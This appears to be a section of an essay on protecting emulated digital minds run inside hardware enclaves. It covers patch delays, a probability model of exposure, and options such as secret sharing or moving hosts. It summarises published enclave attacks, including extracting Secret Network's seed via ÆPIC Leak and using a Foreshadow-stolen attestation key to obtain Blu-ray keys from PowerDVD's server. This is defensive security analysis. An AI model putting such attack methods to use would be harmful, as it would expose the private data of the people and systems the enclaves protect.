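After a break, the vendor writes new microcode or firmware with a higher version number. On the SGX machines in the SGX.Fail study, the motherboard maker then had to build the microcode into the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. The owner then had to install the new BIOS and restart.

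The chip then derives new keys from its new version number. The vendor marks the old version as out of date, so that reports from unpatched machines carry a warning. The vendor also revokes any attestation keys it knows were stolen. Finally, the enclave's operator replaces the secrets that the old keys protected.

An operating system can also load new microcode, which is much quicker. On those machines, though, it did so after the chip had derived its keys, so the update closed the leak but the machine's attestation still showed it as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues note that Intel has since let machines with its newer attestation system raise the version number while running.

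To measure the delays, the team downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first fix on a particular product for a flaw that broke attestation. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to patch half its affected products. HP was fastest at 25 days, and Lenovo was slowest at 125. These figures understate the delays because the team left out products that never got a patch. By comparison, an earlier study of ordinary software found that 78.8% of security fixes were available by the day of disclosure.

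Intel was slow to withdraw trust as well. It disclosed ÆPIC Leak and a related group of flaws on 9 August 2022. Two months later, affected machines still passed attestation as fully trusted, and Intel planned to leave them that way until March 2023. After the researchers contacted it, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November for some machines and to January for popular servers and desktops. For months, a trustee who relied on Intel's attestation could have sent a mind to a machine with a published flaw.

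### Two systems that relied on SGX

The researchers used that gap to attack Secret, the blockchain network whose master key the TEE.fail team later obtained by a different method. All of Secret's enclaves shared a 32-byte seed and derived the keys to every private transaction from it. The network's documentation played down attacks on enclaves as mostly confined to research labs, and its community believed that ÆPIC Leak didn't affect the servers it used.

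Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with a vulnerable chip and joined the network, which required only a valid attestation. The network sent their enclave the seed, and they extracted it. With it, they could have read every private balance and transfer since the network began running private contracts in 2020. They decrypted only their own transactions, to protect users.

Secret Network blocked new machines, worked with Intel to exclude the vulnerable models, and moved to a new seed, and its operators erased the old one. But the old transactions were still on a public blockchain, and nobody could rule out that someone else had already taken the old seed. The researchers advised treating everything recorded up to that point as exposed.

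The other system was PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs and used SGX to hide the decryption keys from its users. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted machines that Intel had marked out of date, presumably because ordinary customers rarely update a BIOS. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an unpatched laptop chip using Foreshadow, an attack that Intel had fixed years before. With that key, they got CyberLink's server to send disc keys to a program running outside any enclave, and then played a disc on a Linux machine without SGX.

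Both companies had to choose between rejecting all outdated machines, which would have shut out paying users, and accepting them, which gave attackers a way in. A mind's trustee would face a harsher choice, because rejecting the machine might mean stopping the mind.

### Why new keys don't rescue a mind

Replacing a stolen key protects later data, as Secret's new seed protected later transactions. A mind's structure and memories can't be reissued, so a stolen copy stays just as usable. The vendor can revoke the machine, the host can install the patch, and the trustee can encrypt the mind under a new key, but these steps only limit further thefts through the same flaw and don't affect the copy already taken.

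A mind can also lose its privacy to a flaw discovered after it has left the enclave. Van Schaik and colleagues warn developers that attackers can often breach an enclave after the fact. Suppose a mind moves out in 2027, and the host keeps its last sealed file and one of the old servers, which is never patched. If researchers publish a new attack on that chip in 2032, the host can use it to extract the sealing key and open the file. The file would lack the mind's last five years but would still contain most of its memories.

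The trustee could avoid this by keeping the storage key on a separate machine and destroying the key once the mind has moved. That works only if the key didn't leak while the enclave was using it.

Some hardware designers now assume that enclaves will have flaws and try to contain the damage. In *KingsGuard* (Allaqband et al., 2026), the processor marks sensitive data and every value computed from it. It writes marked data outside the enclave only if the program reached that point by a route approved in advance. If an attacker has hijacked the program, the processor writes zeros instead. A prototype slowed programs by 5.69% on average and needed 10.8% more circuitry.

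This could stop a bug in an emulator from dumping a mind's memory. It would help less with what the mind says, because every sentence depends on the mind's private state. The processor would mark all of that speech, and the approved route for speech would have to let it through. The design also doesn't cover physical attacks or, by itself, prevent timing attacks, and these two kinds make up much of the table.

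### The chance of exposure over a lifetime

A simple model shows how these risks add up. Both inputs are assumptions. Suppose that serious breaks, meaning flaws that would let the host read the mind, occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and that the host has a probability p of exploiting each one before the fix. The chance that it exploits at least one within T years is

1 − exp(−λ · p · T)

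If there is one break a year and each has a 5% chance of being exploited, the mind's chance of exposure within T years is 1 − exp(−0.05T). That is 39% over 10 years and 92% over 50. Each entry below gives its 10-year and 50-year figures.

| Serious breaks | 1% chance of exploitation | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 2%, 10% | 10%, 39% | 33%, 86% |
| One a year | 10%, 39% | 39%, 92% | 86%, over 99.9% |
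| Three a year | 26%, 78% | 78%, 99.9% | 99.8%, almost 100% |

One break a year is a plausible rate, since nine flaws were found in Intel's 2015 chips over about eight years, though not all nine would have exposed a whole mind. There is no comparable evidence for the 5% chance that a break is exploited. At one break a year, that chance would have to be about one in a thousand to keep the total risk over 50 years below 5%.

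The model's weakest assumption is that a host responds to each break independently. A host that declines to exploit the first flaw out of decency will probably decline to exploit the second, and a host that wants the mind's secrets will try every time. Suppose that 5% of hosts exploit every break and the rest never do. The average chance of exploitation per break is still 5%, but a mind that stays with one host now has at most a 5% chance of exposure, however long it stays. If its host is one of the 5%, its chance of exposure in the first year is 63%.

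The truth is probably in between, because companies change owners and governments change laws. A mind that moved to a new host every year would be closer to the independent case, since each move is another chance to pick a bad host. On this reasoning, a mind with a trustworthy host should be slow to leave it.

Attacks such as DDRop have no fix on existing machines, so a host willing to open its servers has unlimited time to use them. T counts calendar years, which matters for a mind that runs fast. At a thousand times human speed, a mind could live a subjective century in 37 days, with only a 0.5% chance of exposure under the original assumptions, but its stored copies would remain at risk long after that.

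### Whether AI will bring more breaks or fewer

AI is already finding flaws in the systems that enclaves depend on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes two attacks that its researchers developed using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that encrypts enclave memory, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full version. Neither attack affected systems in use. The same model had earlier found and exploited software flaws on its own.

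Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August industry letter. Its signatories expected AI-driven attacks to become more frequent and complicated in the following months, but wrote that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years."

*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an essay on protecting a society of humans and AIs, presents a more confident view. It argues that language models and formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets its specification) could make hacking prohibitively hard, leaving physical devices as the main weakness.

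AI-written proofs could plausibly remove many ordinary programming errors, such as the memory mistakes Intel has had to fix in its TDX module. They would help less against many of the attacks in the table. Foreshadow worked against enclaves with no bugs in their code, because the processor did not behave as specified. To rule that out, a proof would have to cover the processor's internal workings, which vendors keep secret. A trustee also can't use a proof about a chip's logic to detect a wire that someone has attached to the memory bus.

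A proof covers only what its theorem states. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that computer-checked proofs of new attacks depend heavily on how the theorem is worded, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert. A proof that "the host learns nothing from the enclave's output" could be correct even if the host learns a great deal from page faults, if the theorem didn't count those as output.

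Deploying patches is another obstacle. Even if AI wrote every fix within an hour, someone would have to test it, distribute it and restart the machines, and those steps took weeks in the SGX.Fail study. In the model above, tripling the number of breaks would leave the risk unchanged if vendors and hosts also cut the chance of each break being exploited by two-thirds.

AI might also find most existing flaws early, leaving fewer for later. Suppose it triples the rate of breaks for five years, after which the rate falls to one every five years. If each break has a 5% chance of being exploited, the risk over the first ten years rises from 39% to 55%, but the risk over 50 years falls from 92% to 70%. A mind that could wait out the first five years would avoid most of the danger. The lower long-term risk depends on new chips introducing flaws more slowly than they have so far.

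### Weaknesses in the mathematics

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each announced that tests of unreleased AI models had uncovered mathematical flaws in some of the internet's cryptography. Because the flaws are mathematical, they were present long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

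Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), released three days before the announcement, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

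A trustee can't tell from this whether any enclave is affected, but the potential harm is clear. Intel's attestation relies on ECDSA signatures, and a mind's trustee might use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to set up the connection that carries the mind. Someone who could break the signatures could forge attestation reports without touching a chip. Breaking the exchange would let a host that had recorded the mind's arrival years earlier decrypt the recording and obtain the whole mind, even if the enclave had never leaked.

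The trustee can deal with half of this now by using a post-quantum method for the transfer. That protects future moves but not recordings of past ones. The trustee has to wait for the chip vendors to deal with the signatures.

### Owning the hardware

In the discussion of Christiano's proposal for secure homes, one reader asked why a digital person would live on someone else's computers, when most people manage to keep physical control of their own bodies. The reply was that keeping physical control of one's own hardware is "plan A," and that cryptography is for when that fails.

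Owning the hardware rules out most of the attacks in the table. If the mind's trustee runs the operating system and holds the only key to the room, no hostile host can count page faults or fit an interposer. The remaining dangers are more familiar: hackers on the network, burglars, a court order and the people with the key.

A separate, guarded site is expensive for a large mind. The 8,000 servers in the earlier estimates would use about $3.5 million of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting the cost of the machines, the building and the guards. A group of minds could share a site, but each would have to trust the others' choice of guards.

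Location is a problem too. A fast mind would notice even short network delays, so it could be lonely in a private bunker in the countryside. According to the same reply, most digital people would live in densely packed "cities" so that they could talk to one another without long delays. This would probably leave them dependent on other people's infrastructure, a problem that, according to the reply, trust would solve more often than cryptography.

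*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* accepts that any defense can be broken and aims to make breaking in too expensive. For the most important systems, it suggests open hardware from several manufacturers, inspected and wrapped in shielding. It also calls for research on how a small amount of secure hardware could protect a large computation. Christiano's signed counter is one example, although it only prevents an attacker from rewinding the computation, not from reading it.

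### Spreading the mind over several hosts

The same essay recommends distributed computation, so that a mind doesn't depend on a single server. It also recommends the extreme version, multi-party computation, in which no participant can read what it is computing. Multi-party computation would give much better privacy, but running a mind this way would currently require far more network traffic than is feasible.

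Simply splitting a mind among hosts makes full exposure less likely but partial exposure more likely. Suppose three unrelated hosts each run a third of the mind, and each has the 39% chance of exploiting a flaw within ten years. The chance that all three do so, exposing the whole mind, is 0.39³, or about 6%. But the chance that at least one does is 78%, and a third of a mind could include years of memories. After 50 years, the chance that all three have exploited a flaw is 77%.

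The risk falls greatly if each part is meaningless on its own, as when a trustee splits a storage key into random shares. The hosts can then replace their shares every year with new ones for the same key and delete the old ones. A share stolen one year can't be combined with one stolen the next, so thieves need all three in the same year. If each host has a 4.9% chance of losing its share in a given year, the chance of losing all three is about 0.012% a year, or 0.6% over 50 years. This protects a mind in storage very well. A plain slice of a running mind can't be refreshed this way, because a slice copied last year still fits with one copied today.

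### Pausing or moving when a flaw appears

A mind that could pause itself, like the residents in *Secure homes for digital people*, could stay paused during the dangerous period between the announcement of a flaw and the fix.

Foreshadow could read an enclave that wasn't running, so a mind that paused inside its enclave would still be exposed. It would have to save itself encrypted with a key held elsewhere, then clear the machine's memory. Someone other than the host would also have to wake it, because a paused mind can't check whether the patch has arrived, and the host might prefer to leave it asleep.

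If there were one break a year and each patch took the typical 52 days, a mind would spend 14% of its time paused. A mind that normally ran at a thousand times human speed would miss 142 subjective years during each pause. Cloud companies may patch faster than the makers of desktop computers, which would shorten the wait.

The larger weakness is that public warnings come late. Intel knew about Foreshadow for seven months before the announcement, and AMD knew about Fabricked for eight. AMD had a fix for Fabricked ready by the time it told the public, so a mind that paused on hearing the news would have kept running while there was no fix and paused only once one was available.

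Moving to a different make of chip avoids the long sleep. Sending 8,000 terabytes over a single 800-gigabit connection would take about 22 hours. If every server sent its own terabyte at 10 gigabits a second, the transfer would take less than 15 minutes. The main expense is keeping another 8,000 suitable servers ready, with attestations the trustee has already checked. The trustee would also need to hold a recent encrypted copy of the mind outside the host's control, in case the host refused to release it.

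### Whether insecurity is unavoidable

All of these plans assume that someone can eventually build a computer that keeps attackers out. Eckersley and Sandberg tied the safety of brain emulation as a whole to whether this is possible, because they feared political instability if processor time were easy to steal.

Whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure also affects how openly researchers should work. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that if security is achievable, publishing the technology makes it safer. If insecurity is "deep and unavoidable," openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole a mind or some computing power would also have the tools to use it. They see reasons to expect that security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open research and open-source software.

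They published this in 2014, before the first attack in the table, and they had in mind an easier task than the one enclaves attempt. An owner who wants to protect a computer can lock the door, choose the software and watch for intruders. An enclave has to protect a tenant from the owner, who controls the room, the software and the monitoring. Eleven years of broken enclaves therefore give little reason to doubt that careful owners can keep thieves out, but they give strong reason to doubt that a tenant can keep out a determined owner on today's hardware, where several physical attacks have no fix.

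Both publishing an emulator's code and keeping it secret create risks for the mind it runs. Many attacks that track memory accesses work because the attacker has a public copy of the program and knows where it stores data. Keeping the emulator secret would make these attacks harder, but the mind's trustee could no longer check it for back doors, and the host might obtain a copy anyway.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects on society more gradual. A person deciding when to be emulated might think it safer to wait, because if AI is about to uncover many old flaws, the early residents would be living in the machines while it happened.
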